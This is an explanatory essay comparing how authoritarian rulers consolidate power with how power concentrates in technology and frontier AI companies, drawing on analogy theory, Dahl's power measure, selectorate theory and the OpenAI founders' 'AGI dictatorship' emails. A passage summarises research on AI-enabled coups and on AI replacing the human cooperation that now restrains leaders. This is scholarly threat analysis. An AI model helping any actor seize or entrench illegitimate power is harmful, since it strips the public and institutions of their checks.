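# Comparing authoritarian consolidation with the concentration of power in technology companies: how rigorous it can be and where it breaks down

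## What does it mean to compare a technology company's power with an authoritarian ruler's?

Writers on the technology industry often compare its leaders with dictators, or the dominance of a few large firms with the way an authoritarian ruler gathers power. The comparison appears in political theory, international relations, research on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), and the private correspondence of the founders of the leading AI companies. It has practical consequences because the usual remedies for tyranny are elections, independent courts and constitutional limits, while those for an overbearing business are competition law, shareholder votes and the freedom of workers and customers to go elsewhere. How apt the comparison is depends a good deal on which kind of power the speaker means.

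### Power, authoritarian rule and market concentration

The German sociologist Max Weber defined power as the probability that one actor in a social relationship can "carry out his own will despite resistance". In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, the AI governance researchers Stead and Hobbs adapt this to an actor's ability to secure outcomes it favours, including over the resistance of others. The word "including" means their definition also covers a company whose users go along gladly. Under either definition, a claim about power is incomplete unless it specifies whom the actor has power over (its domain) and in what matters (its scope). An employer can tell its staff what to do at work but cannot conscript or imprison them, whereas a government's power over the same people has a far wider scope.

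Political scientists tend to identify authoritarian rule by the democratic features it lacks. The V-Dem Institute, which scores countries on more than 600 attributes, defines an electoral democracy as a country with free, fair and recurring elections, universal suffrage, parties that can compete, and elected officials who actually govern. A liberal democracy also has a legislature and courts that effectively check the executive. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman et al., 2026) counted 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025.

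Authoritarian consolidation is the process by which a ruler removes the people and institutions able to constrain or replace them. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, Svolik (2012) argued that dictators face threats from the masses and from the elites with whom they rule. Some scholars don't limit the word "authoritarian" to regimes. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), a study of AI and authoritarianism, treats it as a set of practices, such as minimising constraints on one's power and containing opposition, which can also occur outside authoritarian regimes. That definition can include companies, but it is also less demanding, since many organisations that nobody would call tyrannies try to shed constraints.

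Market concentration is a different sort of quantity. It is the degree to which a few firms hold most of a market. Economists often measure it with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of every firm's percentage share. Four firms with 25% each score 4 × 25² = 2,500. One firm with 70% and three with 10% each score 4,900 + 300 = 5,200, and a monopoly scores 10,000. The index doesn't measure who could resist whom. The score is the same whether a firm with 70% of a market has to hold its prices down for fear of a new entrant or can dictate terms to a government.

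### The companies that build frontier AI

A frontier developer is a company that builds the most capable AI models. In December 2026 the leaders are three American firms: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google (through its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind). The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) wrote in *Could a company overpower nations?* that their capabilities had been within a few months of one another for the previous couple of years. Chinese companies are some months behind. Wheatley (2026) noted in *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered in...* that nearly all the major Chinese companies publish open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run.

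Frontier AI developers need much the same kinds of resources as they did in 2017, but on an enormously larger scale. In July 2017 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, listed the requirements in an email that OpenAI (2024) later published. He wanted to go from 600 graphics processors, the chips that train AI models, to 5,000, at a capital cost of at most $12 million, and from 55 staff to 200 by January 2020. He thought the hardware for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most tasks, would cost less than $10 billion in all. Six months later his co-founder Greg Brockman listed custom chips, a massive data centre and the best software team. In January 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, helped launch Stargate at the White House, a $500 billion infrastructure plan that was fifty times Sutskever's upper limit.

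No frontier developer supplies all of this itself. Nvidia sells most of the chips (83% of the market by value in early 2026, according to Stead and Hobbs), the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced semiconductors, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google control most of the computing capacity. A company such as Anthropic can therefore have great power over its users and still depend on a few suppliers, one of which also competes with it.

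### Three relations under one name

"Concentration of power in technology" can mean a leader's control inside a company, a few companies' dominance of an industry, or companies' power over the public and the state. Political consolidation has roughly matching levels.

| Level | In the technology industry | In a state |
|---|---|---|
| Inner circle | A founder or chief executive over directors, senior staff and shareholders | A ruler over ministers, generals and party leaders |
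| Rivals and checks | A few companies over their competitors | An executive over courts, legislature and opposition |
| Everyone else | Companies over users, the public and governments | The state over society |

The two kinds of power are most alike in the leader's dependence on an inner circle. Heads of state have always relied on a coalition of officers, intelligence chiefs and officials who could turn on them, and Stead and Hobbs observe that company leaders rely similarly on boards and senior executives. Dual-class shares, which give founders more votes per share than other investors, weaken that dependence.

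The parallel is looser between a company's competitors and the checks on a ruler. Competitors limit what a company can charge, somewhat as an opposition party limits what a government dares to do. But competitors can't overrule a company the way a court can overrule an executive. A company can also come to dominate a market by selling something better, whereas a president who sidelines the legislature removes a check on presidential power, however popular the president may be. Political scientists call this "executive aggrandizement", and Nord and colleagues describe the United States in 2025 as its most rapid case in modern history.

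At the most general level, the comparison is unequal because states claim authority that no higher body can lawfully overrule, while every company operates under some state's law. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026), a paper on how AI companies' visions of the future gain authority, says that states draw on democratic legitimacy, territorial sovereignty and coercive power, and that OpenAI and Anthropic have none of these.

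A founder can have complete control of an obscure company, and shareholders can be free to dismiss a monopoly's managers at will. Evidence about a leader's control of a company therefore settles little about the company's own power, and vice versa, but many arguments overlook this. The political scientist Daniel Drezner, for instance, holds that corporate power is more fleeting than state power. In Atal, Taggart and colleagues' *Oligarchic sovereignty* (2025), a collection of essays on technology billionaires, he points out that none of the ten largest companies by market value in 1980 was still among the ten largest in 2025, while the lists of the ten largest economies for those years overlap by 80%. This is a fair comparison of companies with countries, but it has no bearing on whether a founder is harder to remove than a dictator, because a country can stay on the list after its dictator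 falls.

### Who draws the comparison, and what they want from it

Philosophers of work mostly study what happens inside the firm. Elizabeth Anderson calls employers' rule over their staff "private government" and wants people to judge it by the standards they apply to public authority. The political theorist David Ciepley notes that absolute monarchs once chartered guilds, towns and universities that elected their own leaders, whereas modern democracies charter business corporations whose members have no vote. Alina Utrata takes up this history in her essay for *Oligarchic sovereignty*. She argues that the trouble with corporate power is this lack of democratic governance, and that a corporation governed differently could even protect people against a despotic state.

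Other contributors to the same collection examine founders who act like heads of state. Maha Rafi Atal calls them aspiring sovereigns, citing plans for company towns and privately governed enclaves, and founders' use of their wealth and share structures to capture governments. Utrata stresses infrastructural power, here meaning leverage from controlling a system on which others depend. For example, a company that runs a government's computer systems can switch them off without persuading any official. Erin Lockwood criticizes how founders are held accountable. Voters, impeachment or a coup can remove a head of state, while a founder formally answers to shareholders, and mainly about money. These scholars want some public means of holding founders to account. Their evidence about territory is the weakest, since several of the schemes Atal cites, including an attempt to buy Greenland, failed.

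Writers on AI risk are concerned with how power could become concentrated in the future. *Extreme power concentration*, by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, acknowledges that power is still fairly dispersed, with no country accounting for more than a quarter of world output and no company for as much as 1%. These writers worry that AI could do the work of the many people whose cooperation rulers and executives now need. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes how a small group could seize power using AI in place of human supporters. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how humans could lose influence without any such seizure. Whether companies and states resemble each other today matters less to these writers. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of the field, treats corporate and state concentration as distinct patterns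 with similar outcomes, namely diminished individual agency and concentrated control. Claiming that the outcomes are similar is weaker, and so easier to defend, than claiming that the mechanisms are.

### The founders' own warnings

People inside the industry were using the language of dictatorship before they had many products to sell. Axios' *In Musk v. Altman trial, the entire AI industry lost* (2026) recounts that OpenAI's founders set it up as a nonprofit in 2015 because they feared that a single technology giant would monopolise the most powerful AI. By the summer of 2017 they had concluded that they needed a for-profit company to raise money, and Elon Musk, then the project's co-chair, wanted to be its chief executive. In mid-September he proposed that an investor group in which he held a supermajority should appoint four directors and that the other founders should have three seats.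 He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control", but he expected this to change quickly as the board grew to perhaps sixteen people and his influence fell to a quarter.

On 20 September Brockman and Sutskever replied to Musk in an email headed "Honest Thoughts". They wrote that the proposed structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", although OpenAI existed "to avoid an AGI dictatorship". Musk feared that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, might create such a dictatorship, so they said it made no sense to build a company in which Musk "could become a dictator" if he chose to. They also rejected his assurance that their ability to leave was their greatest power, because they believed the company would matter much more than any individual once it was on track to AGI. Musk answered nine minutes later that he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI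 until they firmly committed to staying.

In the email's argument, control of the board gives control of the company, which gives control of AGI, which makes a dictator. Only the last step justifies the word "dictator", and in 2017, at an organisation of a few dozen people, that step was a conjecture about a technology that did not exist. Without it, Musk was asking for a degree of control that is quite ordinary in a start-up. The remark about leaving is more convincing, because a threat to quit restrains a leader only while the leader needs the people who make it.

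OpenAI released the exchange while defending itself against a lawsuit from Musk, and it chose and captioned the emails to suit its case. ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil over avoiding AI 'dictatorship'* quotes the same passage from emails that emerged in court, so the wording is not in doubt. In the same email, Brockman and Sutskever also told Altman that they could not understand why he wanted the title of chief executive so badly, and asked how AGI connected to his political goals. At the trial in May 2026, Altman testified that the co-founders had felt no single person should control AGI, according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026). Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reported that the advisory jury found Musk had brought his claims too late. Those claims concerned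 a charitable trust and unjust enrichment, so the verdict has no bearing on how dangerous anyone's wish for control had been.

In August 2026, Altman again told an interviewer that a handful of companies or people might end up controlling AI. He said those most frightened of the technology might help bring this about by trading "a lot of liberty for safety". Wheatley read this as a dig at Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who wants more government regulation. Founders' warnings deserve to be taken seriously because they know their industry from the inside, but they tend to warn about other people's power rather than their own. Altman's own company, OpenAI, keeps its strongest models closed.

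### Who rejects it

Economists who see the firm as a set of contracts deny that its head has authority comparable to a ruler's. Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz argued in 1972 that an employer who tells a worker to type a letter has no more power over the worker than a shopper has over a grocer, because either side can end the dealings and neither can impose any further penalty. Their argument works well when both sides can leave easily, but badly for a worker with no other offer or a government like Indonesia's. Sarah Logan notes in *Oligarchic sovereignty* that Indonesia has moved its entire immigration service onto Amazon's servers.

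Scholars of international politics object instead that states are still more powerful than technology companies. They usually criticize the political scientist Ian Bremmer's idea of a "technopolar" world, in which a handful of technology companies now shape politics alongside states, an idea restated in GZERO Media's *Why governments vs. Big Tech is the wrong question*. World Politics Review's *Big tech* calls claims that corporations will surpass states overblown. The Week's *Is big tech its own country? Not really* gives the plainest reason, which is that governments can restrict technology companies or break them up, and companies cannot do the same to governments. Jack Taggart and Seth Schindler, who write alongside Atal in *Oligarchic sovereignty*, think rivalry between the United States and China has brought companies back under national direction. Apple, for example, tried to stay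 neutral and moved part of its supply chain to India and Vietnam, but the Trump administration still reprimanded it for not moving production to the United States.

Bremmer and these critics can both be right, because a state can have lawful authority over a company and still depend on it. EUIdeas' *Between retreat and return* takes roughly this middle position. It finds little sign that the state is retreating, but treats Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of Defense in early 2026, over military uses of the company's AI, as a sign that leading firms may increasingly contest their own government's authority.

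Writers on AI risk disagree in the same way. *Paths to extreme power concentration*, by the pseudonymous nonplus (2026), estimates a roughly 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers intend. Routes involving only an AI company's leader add up to about 8%, mainly because a company must get past its own government, which can see the danger and has the means to act. These are largely gut estimates, as nonplus admits. Cotra is less sure that the government would keep the means to act. If AI speeds up AI research enough, a company's lead of a few months could become a vast gap in capability, and the police and the army might then depend on the company they were supposed to restrain.

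## What would make the comparison rigorous?

Most people who liken technology companies to states, or founders to dictators, are arguing by analogy. They use what they know about rulers to infer something they don't yet know about companies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) sets out the general form. A source (here, the ruler) resembles a target (the company leader) in some known respects, and the source has a further feature, so the target plausibly has that feature too. The conclusion never follows with certainty. Nobody has found an acceptable general rule for separating good analogical arguments from bad ones, but philosophers and political scientists have ways of finding where a particular argument goes wrong.

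### Likenesses and causes

Counting similarities doesn't make the comparison rigorous, because similarities can be irrelevant to the conclusion. The philosopher Peter Achinstein pointed out that "has the same colour as", applied to swans, behaves logically just like "is congruent with", applied to line segments. Nobody would conclude that congruent lines gather in groups because swans of one colour do. Similarly, a founder and a dictator might both have a private jet and a circle of flatterers, but these likenesses have no bearing on whether anyone can remove either of them.

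In 1966 the philosopher of science Mary Hesse proposed laying out an analogy as a table with two columns, one for the source and one for the target. Bartha (2015), in *Analogy in the natural sciences*, repeats her simplest example, which is whether there are humans on the moon, given that there are humans on Earth. The known similarities, such as both being spherical, make up the positive analogy, and the known differences, such as the moon's lack of an atmosphere, make up the negative analogy. The neutral analogy consists of features of the source that nobody has yet confirmed or ruled out in the target, here the presence of humans. Hesse called the similarities and differences across the columns horizontal relations, and the connections within a column, which are usually causal, vertical relations. The argument for humans on the moon fails because humans need an atmosphere, which is a vertical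 relation, and the moon has none.

The same layout works for a ruler and a founder.

| | A ruler who has consolidated power | A founder with most of the votes |
|---|---|---|
| Positive analogy | Chooses the ministers and generals | Chooses the directors |
| Negative analogy | Commands the police and the army | Commands neither |
| Neutral analogy | The inner circle can't easily remove the ruler | Unknown |

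Hesse required an acceptable analogy to include observable similarities, to rest on causal relations within the source, and to have no known essential differences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the last two conditions as sensible but too strict. For example, Benjamin Franklin predicted in 1749 that pointed metal rods would attract lightning, based on twelve properties that lightning shared with electricity in the laboratory, though he knew of no causal link between those properties and the attraction. Which differences are essential also depends on what the argument is meant to prove. A founder's lack of a police force is essential if the conclusion is that critics will be too frightened to speak, but it matters much less if the conclusion is that the directors won't vote the founder out.

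Paul Bartha's theory therefore starts from the vertical relations. Its first requirement, which he calls prior association, is a clear connection in the source between the known similarities and the feature to be inferred. Its second, potential for generalisation, is some reason to think that the same kind of connection could hold in the target, with no critical difference preventing it.

Stead and Hobbs's parallel between a ruler's coalition and a company leader's board and senior executives fits these conditions well. A ruler is restrained by depending on people who can refuse. Companies' lack of armies does not undermine that connection between dependence and restraint. Stead and Hobbs add that AI could let either kind of leader dispense with such people. A better objection would be that courts, lenders and customers restrain a company's leader far more than colleagues do, so losing the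 colleagues would change little.

Even an analogy that passes may show only that an idea is worth investigating, not that it is probable. Some nineteenth-century physicists thought atoms gave off light as tuning forks give off sound, so they searched their spectra for harmonic patterns. Quantum theory later explained the spectra in an entirely different way. Anyone who studies founders with dictators in mind similarly risks seeing purges and loyalists where a more ordinary explanation would do.

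### How far a word can stretch

The word "dictator" raises a separate problem, conceptual stretching. Sartori (1970), in *Concept Misformation in Comparative Politics*, used this term for widening a word's coverage by letting its meaning go vague, and complained that political scientists were doing this as they applied Western terms to more and more countries. His remedy distinguishes a word's extension, the things it applies to, from its intension, the properties a thing must have for the word to apply. To cover more cases without becoming vague, a word must require fewer properties. Sartori called this climbing a ladder of abstraction and borrowed an example from the sociologist Neil Smelser. "Civil service" presupposes a modern state, "administration" applies more widely, and "staff" fits almost any political arrangement.

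A concept can be made more general only up to a point, because it has to exclude something. Sartori's example is the "group" theory of politics, whose proponents never explained what would not count as a group. Their theory applied everywhere by definition, so no observation could count against it.

On the bottom rung, a dictator is someone who rules a state without free elections and without courts or a legislature able to check them. Dropping the state gives "a leader whom nobody inside the organisation can remove or overrule", which fits some founders but excludes any chief executive whose board can dismiss them. The next definition up, "a person with a great deal of power", fits almost anyone in charge of anything. The middle definition is usable if the speaker also drops whatever depended on the omitted properties, such as censorship and political prisons. Definitions of authoritarianism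 as a set of practices become more general in the same way. The stretching begins when someone applies the broader definition to a company but keeps the horror associated with the narrower one.

Sartori argued that two things must belong to the same class before anyone can ask which has more of some attribute, so calling the differences a matter of degree doesn't make the comparison rigorous. In *Comparing and Miscomparing*, Sartori (1991) later gave the name "cat-dogs" to made-up categories whose members have too little in common for any generalisation to hold. A category of "tech autocrats" that included a founder, a chip manufacturer and a government ministry would be a cat-dog.

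### Power over whom, and in what

The political scientist Robert Dahl (1957), in *The Concept of Power*, tried to make statements about power equally exact. His starting point was that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. A useful statement then gives four things. The base is the resources A can draw on, the means are the ways A uses them, the scope is the set of B's responses that A can affect, and the amount is the change A makes to the probability of a response:

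M = p₁ − p₂

Here p₁ is the probability that B responds if A acts, and p₂ is the probability if A does not. In one of Dahl's examples, the US Senate raises taxes with probability 0.4 if the president appeals for it on television and 0.1 if the president doesn't, so M is 0.3. In another, a student has a 0.01 probability of reading a certain book over the holidays. A polite request leaves that probability unchanged, so M is 0, but a threat to fail the student raises it to 0.99, so M is 0.98.

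Dahl's measure, M, is stricter than the definition Stead and Hobbs use, because it doesn't count willing compliance. If a company's users would have done what it wants anyway, M is zero.

An observer can also easily mistake who has power. Dahl imagined a corporate president whose staff immediately obey every new policy, although the head of sales suggested each one first. He thought a record of when each Soviet leader took a position on an issue would reveal a lot about who was running the country. He also described a "chameleon", a senator who guesses how the majority will vote and votes with it. Voting records would rank this senator among the most powerful, although the Senate has power over the senator. A board that always votes with its chief executive may be obedient, or the chief executive may propose only what the board will accept.

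Dahl did not think power could be measured on a single scale. In his example, he could get ten students to an examination on a Friday afternoon, and the New Haven police could stop about half the students who parked near his office from overstaying the limit. He saw no valid way to decide whether he or the police had more power, because the type of response, the number of people and the change in probability don't combine into one figure. A ranking makes sense only among cases that a researcher has reason to treat as comparable, and that reason depends on the purpose of the research.

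Measuring resources is no substitute for specifying the scope and domain of power. Baldwin (1979), in *Power Analysis and World Politics*, explained that resources useful in one setting may be useless or harmful in another. A strong country that fails to get its way may be like a poker player holding "a great bridge hand." Threatening voters with nuclear attack, he noted, would guarantee defeat in an election for mayor of New Haven. Politics also has no equivalent of money, which converts one economic resource into another. Comparing a company's market value with a country's national income therefore reveals little about which could make the other do anything.

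### An index without scores

*The AI Power Disparity Index* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct attempt to apply these ideas to AI. It uses Dahl's four dimensions, calling the amount of power the "degree", and adds some that Dahl and the economist John Harsanyi had suggested: the domain, meaning the number or importance of the people subject to the power, and the costs to each side. Its text describes the cost to those people as that of complying, while its diagram shows the cost of refusing. The cost of refusing is more useful for comparing companies with rulers, because the penalty for defying an employer can be very different from the penalty for defying a secret police force.

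The index would cover four groups: the technology sector, governments, academia and civil society. It would describe each group's power over each of the others separately, which makes twelve relations, each with its own entries for base, means, scope, degree and the two costs. A government's means of power over a company, for instance, include passing laws. Kim and colleagues consider a single figure for an actor's total power futile, although they leave room for some aggregation. They recommend choosing the indicators and data by the Delphi method, in which experts answer rounds of questions anonymously and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds.

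The 2025 paper offers a framework without scores, and no scored version seems to have appeared by December 2026. Kim and colleagues still conclude that the technology sector is gaining power over the other groups. They infer this from cheaper hardware, rising private investment and the wide availability of capable models. All three are bases of power, which Dahl described as inert until somebody uses them. Cheap hardware and widely available models also help a company's rivals and critics. The proposed groups are too broad to show how much control one leader has over one company.

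The nearest published numbers measure something else. *Measuring What Matters* (Mushkani, 2025) reports pilot results for an AI Pluralism Index, which rates how far the people an AI system affects can shape its aims, data, safeguards and use. Even a provider with very few users could score badly on it by ignoring them. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) applies the Herfindahl–Hirschman index to the strength of ties between companies. On the 10,000-point scale, computing and hardware score 540 and models score 360, equivalent to about 18 and 28 equally connected companies. Concentration rose between December 2022 and June 2026 even as more companies joined the network. These low scores are compatible with Nvidia's dominance of chip sales because they are based on ties between companies rather than sales.

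*Power and Control in Complex Networks* (2026) identifies a more general weakness of concentration indices, which is that they don't measure an actor's position in a network or the coalitions it can join. Suppose two shareholders hold 51% and 49% of a company's votes. The index is 5,002, and the first shareholder decides every majority vote. If three shareholders hold 49%, 49% and 2%, the index falls only slightly, to 4,806, but any two can outvote the third, so the smallest shareholder has as much power as each of the others.

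### Testing one sentence

Taken together, these ideas suggest five requirements for a comparison between a company leader and a ruler:

1. Both sides are at the same level, so that an inner circle is set against an inner circle and a public against a public.
2. The claim names the people over whom the leader has power and the matters on which the leader has it.
3. One measure applies to both sides without changing its meaning.
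4. The claim states a mechanism that explains the outcome among rulers and could also operate in companies.
5. It leads to a prediction that could turn out to be false.

Someone might say "this chief executive is a dictator" about the founder of a large AI company who holds 55% of the votes through dual-class shares and so elects every director.

The sentence could be about the founder's power over colleagues, competitors or users. The voting shares are evidence about power over colleagues, so the comparison should be tested at that level. The domain is then the directors and senior staff, and the scope is the company's strategy, spending and appointments. The original sentence fails at this step, because a dictator's domain is a country and the scope extends to imprisonment. The middle rung of the ladder, a leader whom nobody inside the organisation can remove, can still be used for the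 comparison.

Dahl's formula can provide a common measure if it is applied in the other direction, to the inner circle's power over the leader. Let p₁ be the probability that a leader loses office within a year if most of the inner circle wants it, and p₂ the probability if most of it doesn't. The score is p₁ − p₂. With invented figures, a chief executive who answers to an independent board might score 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7, and the founder 0.15 − 0.1 = 0.05. A well-entrenched dictator would also score close to zero. The measure is hard to apply in both settings because people who expect to lose keep their wishes to themselves.

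Leaders of both states and companies can protect themselves by choosing the people who would have to remove them, but there are two differences. A founder's votes count only because courts enforce them, so they protect the founder from colleagues but not from the state. Rebelling is also less dangerous for a director, who loses a board seat, than for a minister, who may be killed. The comparison therefore supports conclusions about the founder's security in office, but not about directors' silence.

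The prediction is that founders with a majority of votes lose their posts less often than chief executives without one after equally poor results. If the rates are the same, the claim is wrong. A sceptic could fairly object that company law alone leads to this prediction, so the comparison with dictators adds nothing. The comparison is worth making only if knowledge of rulers also leads to a less obvious prediction. For example, if secure rulers tend to replace able ministers with loyal ones, then founders who gain voting control should start replacing able directors with loyal ones.

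The defensible version of the comparison is that nobody inside this company can remove its chief executive, who, like many dictators, chooses the people who would have to do it. This version makes no claim about the company's users or about governments.

### The same causes or the same limits

All of this concerns explanatory comparisons, which claim that the same causes operate in both places. Many people who call a chief executive a dictator are making a normative claim, that the chief executive should face the limits a ruler should face. That claim needs a different test, and the law offers a model. In 1932 the House of Lords held a manufacturer liable to a woman who fell ill after drinking ginger beer from a bottle with a dead snail in it, because the manufacturer could foresee such harm and she had no chance to examine the contents. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts,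 a court later extended the duty to engineers whose careless repair made a lift collapse. Another court refused to extend it to a workman hurt by a defective crane, because he could inspect the crane and knew about the defects. Both decisions depended on whether the reason for the duty still applied, not on how closely a lift or a crane resembles a bottle.

One reason for limiting rulers is that their subjects can't easily get away from them. This reason applies less to an engineer with several job offers than to a government whose records sit on one company's servers. Another reason is that people should have a say in the rules they live under, and the freedom to leave doesn't give them one. The parallel-case argument for workplace democracy, which the philosopher Roberto Frega argues against, is a normative comparison based on this second reason.

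Evidence against one kind of comparison may not count against the other. Founders might keep their posts by quite different means from dictators, yet their staff could still be entitled to the protections that citizens have. Even if the means were identical, shareholders who bought their shares knowing that the founder would keep control might have no grounds for complaint.

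## How do authoritarian rulers consolidate power, and how is it measured?

Few dictators begin with absolute power. Most take office at the head of a party, an army or a ruling family whose other members could replace them. Some, like Stalin, gradually become too powerful for those people to remove, while many others lose office to them. Political scientists have tried to explain the difference and to measure how far a particular ruler has consolidated power.

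### The ruler and the allies

Svolik observes in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* that dictators rarely control enough resources to govern alone. Bashar al-Asad, a trained eye doctor, became president of Syria in 2000 with the support of a coalition of old comrades-in-arms, business elites and party officials that his father had assembled for him. The ruler and the allies agree to share power, but the ruler wants a larger share. No independent court can enforce the agreement, so the allies' only effective deterrent is the threat to remove the ruler.

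This threat is a weaker deterrent because the allies can't be sure what the ruler is doing or whether a rebellion would succeed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a successful rebellion is worth 100 to the allies and a failed one is worth 0. Not rebelling is worth 70 if the ruler keeps the bargain and 40 if the ruler breaks it. If the allies know the ruler has broken it, they should rebel whenever their chance of success is above 40%. Suppose instead they see only that the capital's garrison has a new commander, and the appointment is equally likely to be routine or a power grab. Not rebelling is then worth 55 on average, so they should rebel only if their chance is above 55%. With a 50% chance, they would rebel against an open breach but not over this appointment. If the new commander is in fact loyal to the ruler, their chance may then fall to 35%, too low for them to rebel even against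 an open breach.

Svolik calls a dictatorship a contested autocracy if the ruler's allies can still credibly threaten the ruler, and an established autocracy if they no longer can. A ruler has to get away with several power grabs to move from the first to the second, so Svolik expects established autocrats to be rare, though they can emerge in any kind of dictatorship. He had derived the same two outcomes from a formal model in an earlier article, *Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes*.

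Secrecy can't fully explain how rulers consolidate power, because allies can see some moves, such as the arrest of a general. In *Personalism in Dictatorships*, Escribà-Folch and Timoneda review other conditions that help rulers escape their allies' control. A ruler can bargain separately with each member of a divided coalition, pay for patronage with oil money, or rely on a foreign protector. A failed coup also helps, because it gives the ruler a reason to act and makes further threats less credible for a while. In the example above, these conditions would lower the allies' chance of success even if the allies could see everything the ruler did.

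The way dictators fall supports the emphasis on insiders. Svolik counted 316 authoritarian leaders who lost power between 1946 and 2008 other than through natural death or a constitutional process such as an election. He could establish what happened to 303 of them.

| How the leader lost power | Leaders | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Removal by regime insiders | 205 | 68% |
| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
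| Resignation under public pressure to democratise | 30 | 10% |
| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

These are shares of the leaders who fell, so they don't give the risk facing any one ruler. An established autocrat has little to fear from insiders. Svolik points out that Saddam Hussein fell to a foreign invasion and Muammar Qaddafi to an uprising, while Stalin died of a stroke. The categories also overlap. Romania's Nicolae Ceauşescu fell to a popular uprising in 1989, but only after the army refused to keep using force against the crowds.

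### Why a ruler might accept limits

Many dictatorships have politburos, councils and legislatures, which seems odd if rulers want to escape their allies. One explanation is that a ruler also needs to make promises that allies believe. *Formal Models of Nondemocratic Politics* (Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik, 2016) presents a simple version of a model by the economist Roger Myerson, in which a ruler needs help from two allies now and again later.

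Suppose that staying in power is worth 5 to the ruler, and that each of two allies expects a payment of 2 for helping the first time. The ruler's chance of surviving the next crisis is 100% if both allies help, 70% if only one does, and zero if neither does. Paying both leaves the ruler with 5 − 4 = 1. Paying one and cheating the other leaves 0.7 × 5 − 2 = 1.5, so the ruler will cheat, and allies who foresee this won't help in the first place. If a council lets each ally see whether the ruler has paid the other, both will desert a ruler who cheats either of them, so the ruler does best by paying both.

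The council helps only rulers of middling strength. If the ruler had a 50% chance with one ally, cheating would leave the ruler with 0.5 × 5 − 2 = 0.5, and the promise would be credible without a council. A very strong ruler can count on the allies' help whatever happens. The model therefore gives no reason to dismiss every authoritarian institution as a façade, but it suggests testing whether an institution's members can find out what the ruler is doing and act on it together.

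### Coups as coordination games

The hard part of a coup is acting together. In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh argued that a military coup is a coordination game, in which each person's best choice depends on what they expect the others to do. He thought most officers care less about who governs than about avoiding a fight within the army and staying off the losing side. Ten commanders who all dislike the president may therefore stay in barracks if each expects the others to, but join a coup if each expects it to succeed.

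This is why plotters try to capture the radio or television station early and announce that they have already won. Generals also have an advantage over junior officers because they can call meetings and issue orders that shape what everyone else expects. If Singh is right, neither the number of troops behind a coup nor the ruler's unpopularity decides the outcome by itself. A widely hated ruler can be safe as long as everyone believes that nobody else will act.

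Being the strongest member of a ruling group can even be dangerous. Gehlbach and colleagues describe a model by Daron Acemoglu and co-authors in which members of such a group can eliminate one another and then divide the spoils. Suppose A, B, C and D have power of 3, 4, 5 and 10. A, B and C have 12 between them, enough to remove D. They do so because D outweighs any two of them, and could eliminate the other two members of any group of three. Once D is gone, A, B and C are safe from one another. None of them can overpower the other two, and no two will turn on the third, because the stronger of the pair could then eliminate the weaker. Acemoglu and his co-authors compare this with the Soviet leadership's removal of Lavrentii Beria after Stalin's death.

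### The price of loyalty

Selectorate theory, which Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three co-authors set out in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), explains how much a ruler must spend to win support. The selectorate (size S) is everyone with a formal say in choosing the leader. The winning coalition (size W) is the subset whose support the leader needs to stay in office. W is about half of S in a democracy and a tiny fraction of S in a personal autocracy.

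Gehlbach and colleagues reduce the core of the theory to a few lines of algebra. Let R be the government's revenue. A challenger who needs W supporters can promise each of them at most R/W. Once in power, however, the challenger may drop some of them in favour of other members of the selectorate, so each has only a W/S chance of keeping a place. To someone thinking of changing sides, the best possible offer is therefore worth

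(W/S) × (R/W) = R/S

The incumbent's supporters already have their places, so the incumbent can keep their support by paying each of them R/S. This costs W × R/S in total and leaves the incumbent with R(1 − W/S).

Take a selectorate of one million people and a revenue of $1 billion.

| | W = 1,000 | W = 500,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Most a challenger can promise each supporter | $1,000,000 | $2,000 |
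| A defector's chance of keeping a place | 0.1% | 50% |
| Value of the offer to a defector | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Leader's total payment to supporters | $1 million | $500 million |
| What the leader keeps | $999 million | $500 million |

In the smaller coalition, a supporter will take a certain $1,000 over a challenger's promise of a million dollars, because the challenger would almost certainly give the supporter's place to someone else after winning. Under this loyalty effect, the lower W/S is, the more a supporter stands to lose by defecting and the less the leader has to pay to keep that supporter loyal.

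In the full theory, the leader also chooses between private goods, which only the coalition receives, and public goods, which everyone enjoys. Suppose the leader can spend $1 million either on cash for supporters or on clean water worth $50 to each person in the country. A coalition of 1,000 would prefer the cash, which comes to $1,000 each, but a coalition of 500,000 would prefer the water, because the cash comes to only $2 each. The two options are worth the same to members of a coalition of 20,000. A ruler with a small coalition can therefore neglect the water supply while being no greedier than a democratic leader and no less generous to supporters.

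The direction of these effects is more believable than the amounts, since a thousand dollars would not keep many generals loyal. The algebra treats all members of the selectorate as interchangeable, but a general who commands the tanks around the capital is much harder to replace than a party member with a vote. The organisation does not have to be a state, so people can also apply the algebra to a company's shareholders and directors, with the same reservation.

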